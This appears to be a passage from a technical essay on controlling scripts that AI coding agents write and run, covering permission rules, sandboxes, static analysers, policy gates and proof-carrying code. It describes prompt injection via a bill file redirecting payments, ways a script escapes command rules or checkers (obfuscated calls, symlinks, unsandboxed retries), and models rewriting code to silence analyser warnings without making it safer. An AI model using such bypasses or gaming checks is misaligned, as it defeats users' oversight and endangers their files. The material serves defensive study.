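The file name and the command are constants, but what the script will delete cannot be determined from them. String analysis finds that `text` can be any string. The programmer cannot replace the last line with ordinary code without knowing what the script will have to do. Recordings of earlier runs contain scripts that the model wrote for other requests, and the call site looks the same each time. A soundy analyser that skipped the last line would miss the deletion, and a defensive one could not establish anything about the user's files.

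Anyone with access to the model could compute the script from the model and the request, but that would be generating the script rather than predicting it before it exists. An agent's model also usually receives the results of earlier commands as input, and these are not available before the run starts.

The outcome is different if the harness composes the script and the model supplies only a folder name:

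```python
name = model(request)
if name not in ("old", "cache", "tmp"):
    raise ValueError(name)
text = f'import shutil\nshutil.rmtree("build/{name}")'
```

Now there are only three possible scripts, even though a language model still makes the choice. Without the test in the second line, almost all of the script would still be constant, but the name `../../home/ana` could direct the deletion to Ana's home folder, and a name containing a quotation mark could add new statements. Generated code is therefore predictable only if the program restricts what goes into the gaps, even when most of the string is fixed.

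This restriction limits the agent to three deletions the programmer thought of beforehand. People often have agents write scripts because they cannot list the steps in advance.

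## Agents that write a script and then run it

An agent usually writes its scripts during a session, in response to the output of earlier commands. A script that deletes something may be the second or third version of a file, and the user may have approved the command that runs it before that version was written.

### A session with two scripts

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free disk space by deleting build files older than 30 days. The agent can write files and run shell commands in the project folder. It starts with a script, `clean.py`, that only lists the files:

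```python
import os, time
for folder, _, names in os.walk("build"):
    for name in names:
        path = os.path.join(folder, name)
        if time.time() - os.path.getmtime(path) > 30 * 86400:
            print(path)
```

The script searches the `build` folder and its subfolders and prints the path of each file last changed more than 30 days ago. After reading the list, the model changes `print(path)` in the last line to `os.remove(path)` and runs the script again.

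| Step | What happens | What a rule on tool calls can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | The harness sends the model the request and a description of the tools | Nothing, because there is no tool call yet |
| 2. Model output | The model asks to write `clean.py` | The tool's name, the path and the full text of the script |
| 3. File write | The harness saves the file | Nothing new |
| 4. Command | The model asks to run `python clean.py` | The 15 characters of the command |
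| 5. Process | Python runs the script, which prints the list | Nothing, because the script makes no tool calls |
| 6. Output | The harness adds the list to the text it sends the model | The list, if the harness keeps results for later rules to use |
| 7. Next script | The model asks to change the last line of `clean.py` | The path and the new line |
| 8. Command | The model asks to run `python clean.py` | The same 15 characters as in step 4 |
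| 9. Process | Python deletes the old files one by one | Nothing |

The session needs only four tool calls, two to write the file and two to run it. A rule based only on the command must treat steps 4 and 8 the same way, although the first run lists files and the second deletes them. Allowing the command is therefore safe only if every version of `clean.py` that could be there when Python runs is acceptable.

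A harness could require a new approval whenever `clean.py` changes. That would be enough for this script if its environment stayed the same, but not for a script that starts other programs. If the last line were `subprocess.run(["make", "clean"])`, the instructions for deleting files would be in the `Makefile` that `make` reads, and someone could change that file without changing the command or the script. A rule on the command's text constrains the deletion only if it also covers the script and everything the script starts.

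Saved approvals make this a practical problem. In Claude Code, a user can approve a shell command and choose not to be asked again. According to Anthropic, this can save a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, whereas an approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic gives `npm test *` as an example of a saved rule. The command `npm test` runs whatever test command the project's `package.json` lists, and a coding agent may edit that file during ordinary work. The approval can therefore still apply after the code the user meant to approve has changed.

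### Why agents get code as well as single operations

A designer could avoid scripts by giving the agent only narrow tools, such as `list_files` and `delete_file`. Each deletion would then be a separate tool call with a path that a rule could check, but the model would have to produce every call.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how this adds up. Suppose there are 200 old files, the model starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and history, and each tool call with its result adds 100 more. If the agent deletes one file per turn, the model has to take in 5,000 tokens for the first deletion, 5,100 for the second, and so on:

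```text
200 × 5,000 + 100 × (0 + 1 + ... + 199) = 2,990,000 tokens
```

If the printed list in the session with two scripts adds another 2,000 tokens, the model takes in 5,000, 5,100, 7,200 and 7,300 tokens for its four tool calls, or 24,600 in total. The real difference may be smaller, because some harnesses accept several tool calls in one turn and some providers charge less for text that the model has already processed. But the number of tokens the first method uses grows with the number of files, while the script's last line stays the same for 200 files or 20,000.

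Code has other advantages. The script applies the same 30-day test to every file, whereas a model that makes 200 separate choices could get one wrong. A script can also combine operations in ways the tools' designer did not foresee, and an agent can save it for later. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) cites Voyager, a Minecraft agent that built a library of executable code as reusable skills.

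The script brings these savings but makes the deletions harder to check. If the agent made 200 deletions through narrow tools, a rule could examine each path first. When the agent runs a script instead, the rule can examine only the program's text and the command that starts it, because the individual deletions are not tool calls.

### How agent scripts differ from evaluated strings

In the studies of `eval`, most strings came from templates and data formats that programmers chose. Even when a string depended on a user, the program often fixed most of it. An agent's model writes the whole script, including the parts that a template would have fixed. The programmer who built the harness may never have considered the script's task, such as deleting build files.

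How often the text repeats also depends on its source. Most call sites in the R study always received expressions of the same shape, whereas a harness can launch every script from a single line of its own code, whatever the user asks for. Even within one session, the scripts at steps 2 and 7 share their first five lines and differ only in the important one.

Untrusted content can influence both kinds of code, but it can reach an agent's script in more ways. In a program that evaluates `"foo." + x`, an attacker has to get text into `x`. In an agent session, anything the model reads, including a file name in the list from step 6, may affect any line it writes next.

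*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured this kind of influence on tool calls with AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads during a legitimate task. In one test, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill's file contains a message telling the agent to send money to a different account. Without a defence, an agent based on the 26-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 carried out the attacker's goal in 46.5% of the banking tests. The figure ranged from 7.3% for office work to 70.5% for messaging. These agents called named tools, so the percentages do not apply directly to agents that write scripts. Still, text that can change the recipient of a payment could presumably also change a path in a script.

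Timing often makes an agent's script easier to check than code generated by a web page. A web page typically builds a string and evaluates it immediately, and pausing the page for a thorough analysis would annoy the visitor. An agent's harness receives the complete script before running it, and the user is used to waiting several seconds for the model, so there is time to run an analyser or show the script to a person.

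The script may also be easier to analyse than a general-purpose program for the same job, because the model wrote it for one request and could put `"build"` directly in the code. An analyser can then determine where the search for files begins, unlike with the earlier script, which read its target from a configuration file. This advantage disappears if the script downloads more code or calls `exec` on something it reads.

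### Which rules also apply to started processes

In current coding agents, the harness checks rules before an action, and the operating system applies limits during it. The rules and the limits do not cover the same actions.

| Control | What it applies to | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission rules | All tools, including the built-in file tools; for shell commands, the text of the command | Before the tool runs |
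| Claude Code sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in file and web tools | While the command runs |
| Codex command rules | The beginning of the command's text | Before the command runs |
| Codex sandbox | Built-in file operations and the commands that Codex starts | While the operation or command runs |

In the session above, Claude Code therefore applies different controls to writing the script and running it. Its permission rules determine whether the built-in tool may write `clean.py`. Once Python has started, only the sandbox, if it is on, limits what the script can do.

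The sandbox doesn't restrict Claude Code's own tools, so an entry that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool. Anthropic states that Claude Code does merge the paths in its permission rules into the sandbox's settings. A permission rule against reading a file therefore also stops a Python script from reading it, but only when the sandbox is on.

A guide from the University of Vermont, updated in August 2026, makes the same distinction for the university's users. It recommends permission rules set by an administrator for paths the agent should never touch, because users can't override those rules but can loosen the sandbox's limits on reading. However, the rules cover scripts only when combined with the sandbox.

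According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the sandbox covers both kinds of action because it applies to the commands Codex starts and to built-in file operations. Local commands run in the sandbox by default, and it typically limits the agent to the current workspace. Network access is off by default. If a user turns it on, the rules on destinations also apply to scripts and any programs those scripts start. Command rules are a separate control and match an exact prefix of the command, so a rule that allows commands beginning with `python clean.py` would apply to both versions of the script.

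Both products can run commands with fewer limits. Codex asks for approval when a task needs to go beyond the sandbox. In Claude Code, the agent may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and if a permission rule allows the command, the retry runs without prompting the user. A saved approval for `python clean.py` could therefore let a later version of the script run with the user's full access. Users can turn these retries off.

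They can also exclude specific commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an exclusion covers an interpreter or a script in the working folder, the agent can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox.

Command rules still help reduce mistakes and spare the user unnecessary questions. But Anthropic says that a rule against a command covers the form of the command the agent usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

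Other harnesses also separate proposals from actions. Agentao, an open-source harness designed for use inside other applications, passes the model's proposed actions through permission checks and records what happened. Jin and colleagues state that it makes an agent's permissions and actions easier to control and inspect but provides no formal safety guarantees.

### Auditing the harness before a session

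All these controls depend on the harness working correctly. Unlike the scripts, its code exists before the session, so static analysis can examine it. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied static analysis to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to the shell, files, browser and stored passwords. Their framework, ClawAudit, looks for security flaws in the code that builds prompts, loads extensions, starts tools and checks permissions.

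The researchers identified three places where outside data enters a more privileged part of the system: where the user's input reaches the agent's core, where the core passes work to tools, and where the agent contacts the network. They then used STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of security threat, to derive five categories of flaw, which concern prompts, tool execution, isolation, network communication and authorisation.

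They wrote rules for these categories for two existing analysers. The 47 rules for Semgrep, which matches patterns in the structure of code, include three for web-page flaws outside the five categories. They wrote 30 queries for CodeQL, which can also follow some relations between functions. One query looks for code that joins a folder name to a path from a suspicious source without checking that the result stays inside the permitted folder. The guarded `delete` function described earlier contains such a check.

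To write and test the rules, Zhang and colleagues collected 602 public security notices about OpenClaw, published between January and May 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could obtain the flawed source code. According to an appendix, only 365 of the notices linked to a fix, which is hard to reconcile with the 446. They wrote the rules from 229 notices published before April and tested them once on the 217 later ones. Adding the new rules to Semgrep's standard ones raised the share of flaws detected in the later notices from 21.7% to 66.8%. With CodeQL, the share rose from 13.8% to 75.1%.

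In these figures, a flaw counted as detected if the analyser issued any warning about any file that the developers had changed to fix it, even if the warning concerned something else. The test also included no code known to be safe. On OpenClaw's full source of 16,433 files, the new rules produced 3,473 warnings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. One reviewer examined 25 from each and judged six of the 50 correct, a precision of 12%. Rules that produce so many false alarms will sometimes flag the right file by accident, so the true detection rates may be lower. They could also be higher in some cases, because a correct warning in an unchanged file did not count.

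Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and others. They studied only one agent and only flaws that had already been reported. The rules did poorly on flaws that depend on what the developers intended, such as a missing entry in a list of forbidden items. Semgrep with the new rules detected 37.5% of these cases and CodeQL 50%. An analyser can't distinguish such code from correct code without a specification of what the list should contain. Anyone who maintains a list of forbidden commands has the same difficulty spotting missing entries.

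The audit also does not cover scripts that the agent writes later. It can find a permission check that runs after the action it should have prevented. But it would not flag a harness for starting `clean.py` at the model's request, because the harness is designed to do that.

Static analysis can be much more precise when it looks for a narrower problem. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, an analyser that looks for agent loops which could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Like ClawAudit, it analyses fixed code, and Hou and colleagues assume that the agent's code, settings and tool definitions do not change after deployment. IAL-Scan reported 74 possible failures in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, a precision of 91.9%.

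In one confirmed case, the loop continued for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and each turn sent the growing history back to the model. An analyser can't tell from the source code when the model will stop, but it can often tell whether the program limits the number of turns, because that depends on what the programmer wrote. The 91.9% is the share of warnings that were correct, and doesn't measure how many unlimited loops the tool missed.

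### A verified gate on tool calls

The NOMOS system, which Yu and colleagues built, turns a written policy into rules that check each tool call before it runs. A language model translates the sentences of the policy into candidate rules. Ordinary software then tests these rules for defects and discards or repairs the faulty ones. During a session, a fixed program called the gate applies the rules without consulting a model. In simplified form, its decision is:

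```text
check(tool, arguments, facts) → allow or block
```

Each rule specifies the tools it guards and a condition to test. Some rules block a call while the condition holds, such as when a booking is in a class that cannot be changed, and others block it until the condition holds, such as when the user must first confirm a change. The gate tests these conditions using tool results and what the user writes, never the agent's claims. Text hidden in a bill therefore cannot establish that the user approved a payment, even if it causes the model to say so.

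"Verified" refers to the form of the rules. A shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that look up the customer's identity, so the agent could never have started. NOMOS detected the problem and removed those two tools from the rule.

In the airline policy, 29 of 79 candidate rules had structural defects of this general kind, as did 7 of 53 in the shop's policy. After the software also merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. Yu and colleagues state that these tests do not show that a rule means the same as the policy's sentence, or that two rules together will never block all progress.

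In tests with simulated airline customers, 66.3% of the calls that changed something broke the policy without the gate, and 2.6% did with it. The results on AgentDojo, with the same Gemma model, also show what this protection costs:

| Tasks | Attack success without gate | Attack success with gate | Ordinary tasks completed without gate | Ordinary tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
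| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The collapse in messaging occurred because the rules let the agent act only on channels, people and links that the user has named, but ordinary messaging tasks often involve a link or person that the agent finds by reading. The zero for banking also needs qualifying, because in 8 of 288 tests the agent made a payment that the attacker had requested, which the policy allowed because the user had paid the recipient before. The company behind NOMOS has not released the software, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but cannot repeat the whole process.

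All the published rules cover named operations, such as `send_money` and `delete_file`, and none covers a tool that runs code. The design implies that adding such a tool could let an agent bypass a rule. Suppose the office agent gets a tool called `run_python`, whose only argument is `code`, and the policy says "Delete only files that the user has named." The existing rule checks the file given to `delete_file`. If the agent instead runs code that calls `os.remove("thesis.txt")`, the deletion happens inside the Python process and is not a tool call, so the rule never applies.

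Extending the rule to `run_python` would not help, because the rule's condition checks for an argument that identifies a file, and `run_python` has none. NOMOS tests for this mismatch and would remove `run_python` from the rule. The remaining rules would pass verification, and the gate would allow any code that no other rule blocked. A new condition could examine `code` itself, but it would be a static analyser with the limits described earlier.

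A rule that requires the user's confirmation would still work, because it does not depend on the arguments. In NOMOS, each confirmation covers only one attempt, so the second `python clean.py` in the session above would need a new one, even though the command had not changed. If every tool call goes through the gate and the gate is correct, the interpreter does not start without a fresh confirmation. This guarantee does not cover which files the code deletes once it has started. In terms of the earlier interpreter U, the gate can shrink the set of accepted programs, but it does not change what an accepted program can do.

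An interpreter could also weaken the rules for other tools. Yu and colleagues note that the gate depends on tools returning results it can inspect, and that tools returning only free text would undermine the gate. A script can print anything, including a line that looks like a record of an earlier payment. If the gate accepted that line as fact, the agent's code could satisfy the condition of a rule meant to restrain the agent.

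## Checking each piece of generated code just before it runs

A load-time check inspects a piece of generated code after it exists and before it runs. The whole script exists by the time Python starts `clean.py`, and a string exists in full by the time a program passes it to `exec`. Judging code by its text works best at this point, because the checker does not have to predict what a model will write and can still reject a harmful script before it deletes any files.

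Suppose a harness sends every new script to a checker that enforces the rule "Delete nothing outside the build directory". By Rice's theorem, a checker that stops every harmful script must also reject some harmless ones. Many users would accept these rejections, since the model can try again with a simpler script.

### Four conditions for a guarantee

The check guarantees that no script breaks the rule if the system meets four conditions:

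1. Every route to execution passes through the check.
2. The text that the checker reads is the text that runs.
3. If checked code creates more code, the new code goes through the check too.
4. The check is sound for the language of the code.

The first piece of code to run has passed a sound check, so it cannot break the rule. Any code it generates, directly or through other generated code, must pass the same check before running, so no code that could break the rule ever starts.

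Each condition can fail separately. The first fails if the harness checks scripts that the agent starts with `python` but ignores a `Makefile` that it starts with `make`. The second fails if another process edits `clean.py` between the check and the run. The third can fail with a script like this, in which `download` fetches text from a server:

```python
code = download()
subprocess.run(["python", "-c", code])
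```

The harness can read both lines, but the code that deletes files arrives after the check. A sound checker would have to reject this script unless something also checked `code`. The fourth condition fails if the checker searches only for `os.remove`, because `getattr(os, "rem" + "ove")` returns the same function.

A sound check must also account for changes that earlier scripts have made. One script could turn `build/old` into a link to Ana's home folder, and a second could then delete `build/old/thesis.txt`. The path in the second script is a constant and appears to be inside the build directory, but the script deletes a file in Ana's home folder.

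The first and third conditions depend on more than the checker. If a running script can start another program directly, it can avoid the check. A guarantee based on checking text therefore requires either that the checker reject every script that might do this or that something outside the script, such as the operating system, prevent it.

### Built-in checks in Java and WebAssembly

Java comes close to meeting all four conditions for a narrow policy. Earlier, a Java program downloaded an array of bytes and turned it into a class. Before the Java virtual machine runs code from such a class, its bytecode verifier works through each method and tracks the types of the values that every instruction receives. Take a method that ends with these two instructions:

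```text
iconst_5    put the whole number 5 on the stack
areturn     return the top of the stack as a reference to an object
```

If the machine ran this code, a program could use a number as the location of an object and might reach data it should not be able to access. The verifier rejects the method because `areturn` needs a reference and would receive a number. It would reject the method even if the two instructions came after a test that always fails, because it does not evaluate tests. This keeps the check fast and ensures that it finishes, but it also makes the verifier reject some harmless code.

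Classes that a program generates during a run go through the same verifier, and the machine runs the copy that it has loaded, so later changes to a file have no effect. But a Java program can call machine code compiled from another language, which the verifier never examines, and some versions of Java let the user switch verification off. The policy also covers only the correct use of types and a few related rules, so a class that deletes Ana's thesis through Java's ordinary file library passes.

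WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers and other programs can run, has a similar check called validation. It confirms that each instruction receives values of the right type and that jumps lead only to permitted places. Checks made while the program runs handle what validation doesn't cover. For example, the program stops if it tries to read outside its own memory.

A WebAssembly module cannot overwrite its instructions, because they are not in the memory it can write to. It can run new code only if the surrounding program loads another module, which must also pass validation. The surrounding program decides which outside functions a module can call, but validation does not check how the module uses them. For example, if one of these functions deletes files, a valid module can call it with any path.

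### Code that arrives with a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula describes a way to check more demanding policies with a simple checker. The recipient of the code, called the consumer, publishes a safety policy. The producer supplies the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. After checking the proof, the consumer can run the code repeatedly without further checks.

A tiny invented example shows the steps. The consumer has a table with `n` entries, numbered from 0, and promises to give the code a number `i` that is at least 0. The policy permits reading `table[k]` only if `k` is at least 0 and less than `n`. The producer sends this code:

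```text
1  if i >= n goto 4
2  x = table[i]
3  return x
4  return 0
```

The consumer works backwards through the code to find what must be true before each line for the rest to be safe:

```text
line 4:  no requirement
line 3:  no requirement
line 2:  0 ≤ i and i < n
line 1:  if i < n, then (0 ≤ i and i < n)
```

Line 2 reads the table, so its requirement comes from the policy. Line 1 passes this requirement on only for the path that reaches line 2. Adding the consumer's promise gives the verification condition, the statement that the producer has to prove:

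```text
if 0 ≤ i, then (if i < n, then (0 ≤ i and i < n))
```

The producer's proof has five steps:

```text
a.  0 ≤ i                    assumption
b.  i < n                    assumption
c.  0 ≤ i and i < n          from a and b
d.  if i < n, then c         from c, without assumption b
e.  if 0 ≤ i, then d         from d, without assumption a
```

The consumer computes the condition from the code it received, confirms that each step of the proof follows by a permitted rule, and checks that the last step matches the condition, so it does not need to trust the producer. If somebody changes line 2 to read `table[i + 1]`, the consumer computes a condition that requires `i + 1 < n`. The old proof no longer matches, and no valid proof exists, because the condition is false when `i` is the last position in the table.

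If somebody changes line 4 to `return 7`, the condition stays the same and the consumer accepts the code. The code gives a different answer but still reads only permitted entries. Necula points out that any tampered code that still passes the check obeys the policy.

His example is a hand-optimised machine-language function that adds up the numbers in a list. He proves that any function accepted under his policy reads only valid memory and, if it finishes, returns a whole number. The policy does not require the right total, so a function that always returned zero could pass.

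Necula and Lee (1996) had applied the idea to the kernel, the core of an operating system, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. In one application, programs supply small filters that select which network data they receive. Necula reports that filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in an established system, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs.

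The consumer has to trust the policy, the rules for computing the condition and the proof checker, but not whoever wrote the code. This suits code written by a language model, since the checker rejects a false proof whatever its source. Writing valid proofs is difficult, however. For a loop, the producer must supply an invariant, a statement that is true each time the loop starts again. Necula calls finding invariants very difficult in general and doubts that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size. He thinks it is more promising to have compilers produce proofs as they translate programs.

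Producers can also add run-time tests that make a proof easier, such as the one on line 1 of the example. The original `clean.py`, which reads its target from a file, would need a test that refuses targets outside the build directory. A proof would then be possible, though the consumer would also need exact rules for how Python, its libraries and the file system behave.

Necula only suggests that a richer logic might support proofs about code that generates more code. A consumer using his system could satisfy the third condition by preventing programs from running new code, or by requiring a separate proof for each new piece.

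### Proofs about code that changes

Most methods for proving facts about programs assume that the instructions in memory stay fixed. In 2007, Cai and colleagues presented a logic that instead treats instructions as ordinary data, so a proof can describe which instructions are at an address before and after the program overwrites them. They used the logic to verify a series of realistic programs that load, generate or alter code as they run, so run-time code generation does not by itself rule out proof.

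Tools have since automated part of this work. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser that extracts facts about memory safety from such programs, with a formal proof that the analyser is correct. Its creators ran it on several of the 2007 examples.

In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen proves the correctness of a compiler that produces machine code while a program runs. One version generates all the machine code at once, and another generates each part when the program needs it. The proof includes a model of the processor's instruction cache, which holds copies of recent instructions. This matters because a processor could run an old copy of an instruction after the program has changed the original in memory.

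In each of these cases, the researchers could study a particular program, including the part that creates the new code. A compiler translates its input by fixed rules, so a proof can cover everything the compiler will generate. Nobody has comparable rules for what a language model will write, so researchers normally can't prove anything about an agent's script until it exists.

The properties that these methods guarantee differ greatly:

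| Method | What it guarantees | What the code could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Java bytecode verification | Instructions use values of the right type | Delete any file that the process may delete |
| WebAssembly validation | Instructions use the right types and jump only to permitted places | Misuse any function that the surrounding program supplies |
| Necula's policy for adding up a list | The code reads only valid memory and returns a whole number if it finishes | Return the wrong total or run forever |
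| Myreen's compiler | The machine code is a correct translation | Any harm that the original program would do |

A proof could also cover deletions if somebody defined them precisely enough in the policy.

### Controls on the entry point

Some controls determine only whether new code may start. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, a set of rules about what a page may load and run. If the policy restricts scripts and doesn't include the `unsafe-eval` exception, the browser won't run strings passed to `eval`, the `Function` constructor or `setTimeout`. This blocks common ways of turning injected text into code, but the page's ordinary scripts can still do anything an evaluated string could have done.

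A page can also contain its own small interpreter, written in ordinary JavaScript, that reads a string and carries out the steps described in it. The browser treats the string only as data. The Content Security Policy specification describes the policy as an extra layer of defence and warns against relying on it as the first protection from injected content.

Python's audit hooks are functions that Python calls when certain events occur, such as a use of `exec`, a module import or the start of another process. A hook can stop an event by raising an error. For `exec`, the hook receives the compiled code, so it could apply a load-time check. Blocking `exec` altogether would also block imports of modules from source files, because Python uses `exec` for them.

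Python's documentation warns that audit hooks are not suitable for building a sandbox, and that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks that a Python program has added. A hook also works only in its own process, so if a script starts `python job.py`, the new process has no hook unless something installs one there. Audit hooks can give a harness a useful record of what non-malicious code does, but they do not ensure that all new code is checked.

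### How well analysers judge finished code

Most agents run scripts in general-purpose languages such as Python, and the scripts come without proofs. A harness that checked them today would probably use an ordinary analyser. Several recent studies have tested such tools on code whose full text was available.

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built the 145 tasks in *A.S.E 2.0* from real security flaws in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they cut the flawed part, typically about ten lines, out of a file and asked a language model to rewrite it from a description that did not mention attacks or defences. They then tested whether the new code worked, and they attacked it with a working exploit. In one task, the code had to read the dimensions of a GIF image. If it did not reject a width of zero, an attacker could crash the program with a division by zero.

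The models produced 28,984 pieces of code that passed the functional tests, and the exploit succeeded against 21,945 of them. The researchers also ran two analysers, CodeQL and Joern, with queries designed for the type of weakness in each task. The exploit worked on 87% of the pieces the analysers flagged (precision), but they flagged only 60% of the exploitable pieces (recall).

These figures imply that about 63% of the pieces without a warning were exploitable. The share is high partly because every task came from a known vulnerability, so it does not apply to ordinary code. Even so, a harness that ran every piece that had no warning would have run nearly 8,800 exploitable ones.

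The exploits also missed some flaws. The analysers flagged 27% of the pieces that resisted attack, and some of those warnings may have correctly identified a flaw that the exploit did not trigger. When the team tried variants of the exploits on a sample of the tasks, the variants broke 7.3% of the pieces that had resisted the original attack.

The missed flaws included faulty bounds checks that let a program go one position past the end of its data. These checks were in the code the analyser examined, so code generated later did not cause the misses.

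Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared warnings from two other analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, with separate security tests. The results for working programs by one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, varied widely across three sets of Python tasks:

| Tasks | Insecure programs among all working programs | Insecure programs among those with a warning | Share of insecure programs with a warning |
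|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On BaxBench, programs with a warning were no more likely to be insecure than working programs in general. The analysers' high recall on RiskyPy is less impressive because they gave warnings for 89.6% of all working programs. The benchmark's creators had also selected tasks that tended to trigger such warnings. A language model judged whether the RiskyPy programs were secure, and two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33.

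A harness that rejects a script would probably tell the model why and let it try again. Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of giving models the analyser's warnings. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but security improved significantly in only two, according to the separate judge. A model can therefore use the warnings to get its code past the analyser without making the code much safer.

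Warnings can also lead a model to break working code. The BaxBench tasks required programs to accept network connections from outside their container, but one Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave priority to the task.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills for the OpenClaw agent. A skill is a package of instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs, a static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in text and code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the abilities it claims. The scanners flagged 35,600 skills in total, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner, and only 468 by all three.

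The comparison measures agreement, not accuracy, because the registry's final verdicts came mostly from a language model that had the scanners' results. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA. Some disagreement is reasonable, since the scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150, the static analyser 26 and SkillSpector 14.

Whether a skill is acceptable can also depend on information outside its code. SkillSpector's warnings about sending data elsewhere were slightly more common among skills that the registry labelled clean than among those it labelled suspicious. A skill that summarises email has to send the summary somewhere, which is fine if the user knows about it.

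These studies measure vulnerabilities and suspicious content, not harmful effects. A script can delete the wrong folder without having a flaw an attacker could exploit, and a vulnerable program may never harm anyone. We therefore cannot infer from a 60% recall for vulnerabilities what share of wrong deletions an analyser would catch. Most of the tools are also bug finders that do not claim to be sound.

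### What VeriGuard proves

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof to agents differently, by turning a user's security request into a Python function that decides whether to allow each action. A language model writes the function and the constraints that the function should satisfy. The system asks the user to settle any ambiguities or, if no user is available, chooses the most plausible reading. It then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier for Python, which tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If the tests or the proof fail, the model revises its work.

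For a request to delete files only in the build folder, a simplified function might look like this:

```python
def policy(arguments):
    if arguments["folder"] == "build":
        return True, "inside the build folder"
    return False, "outside the build folder"
```

The constraint is that the function returns `True` only if `folder` is `build`. A verifier can prove this for every possible value of `folder`.

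When the agent proposes an action in VeriGuard, a language model reads the available text about the agent and the action and fills in the checking function's arguments. Suppose the agent proposes `python clean.py`, and the model fills in `build` as the folder to be deleted because the user asked for a build clean-up. If the configuration file instead contains the path of Ana's home folder, the function allows the action and the script deletes her files. The proof is still valid, because it covers only what the function does with the value it receives.

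The paper's introduction describes verifying the code for an action, but the method and experiments verify the policy function instead. A language model still supplies the constraints and arguments without proof. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user confirming that the constraints match what they want.

On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from about 50% or more to zero with each of four language models. A simpler defence, which asked a language model directly whether an action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their ordinary tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before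 they added formal verification, so these tests do not show how much protection the proof provides.

In a separate test of rules for web agents, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. Even with a proof about the policy function, VeriGuard can miss forbidden actions or block permitted ones, because the function can receive the wrong arguments or enforce constraints that do not match the rule.

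## Limiting what generated code can do, whatever it says

A harness can also run a script without judging its text, provided the script starts with so little authority that even the worst possible version could do only limited damage. If the code a script creates never gets more authority than the script started with, nothing it writes can cause an effect outside that authority. This argument applies to every script a model could write, but it depends on four premises about the software around the script and does not cover what the code does within its limits.

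### Permission and authority

A program's authority, as defined earlier, includes the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. Its permissions cover only what it may do to objects it can access directly. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) illustrates the difference with Alice, who may write to a computer's password file, and Bob, who may not. Bob may send messages to Alice, who writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file, though he lacks permission to write to it directly.

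The same can happen with `clean.py`. Suppose the operating system denies the script access to Ana's home folder but lets it contact a backup service that runs with all of Ana's rights. If the service deletes any folder that a caller describes as out of date, the script has the authority to delete her thesis. A list of the script's permissions would show only its connection to the service.

A program's exact authority is hard to work out, because it depends on what every program involved will eventually do. Miller compares it with sets that are easier to compute:

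| Set | Difficulty | Can an analyst use it to rule out an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The program's current permissions | Trivial | No, because it omits indirect effects |
| The authority it will eventually have | Intractable | Yes |
| An upper bound based only on which objects can reach which | Easy | Yes, but it includes many effects that will never occur |
| An upper bound that also uses the known behaviour of some programs | Harder, but feasible | Yes, and it includes fewer such effects |

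If an upper bound on the script's authority does not include deleting the thesis, the script's true authority doesn't either. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas for a small model language. The easy bound assumes that a program may do anything its connections allow, so an analyst can compute it without the program's text, even for code that nobody has written yet.

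### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else owns. The program could do its job badly, which would give the customer evidence for a complaint, or it could leak the data to the program's owner, which would generally leave no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

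He wanted a method that would stop any confined program from leaking data. The method did not have to keep every program running properly, because one that tried to leak data might fail.

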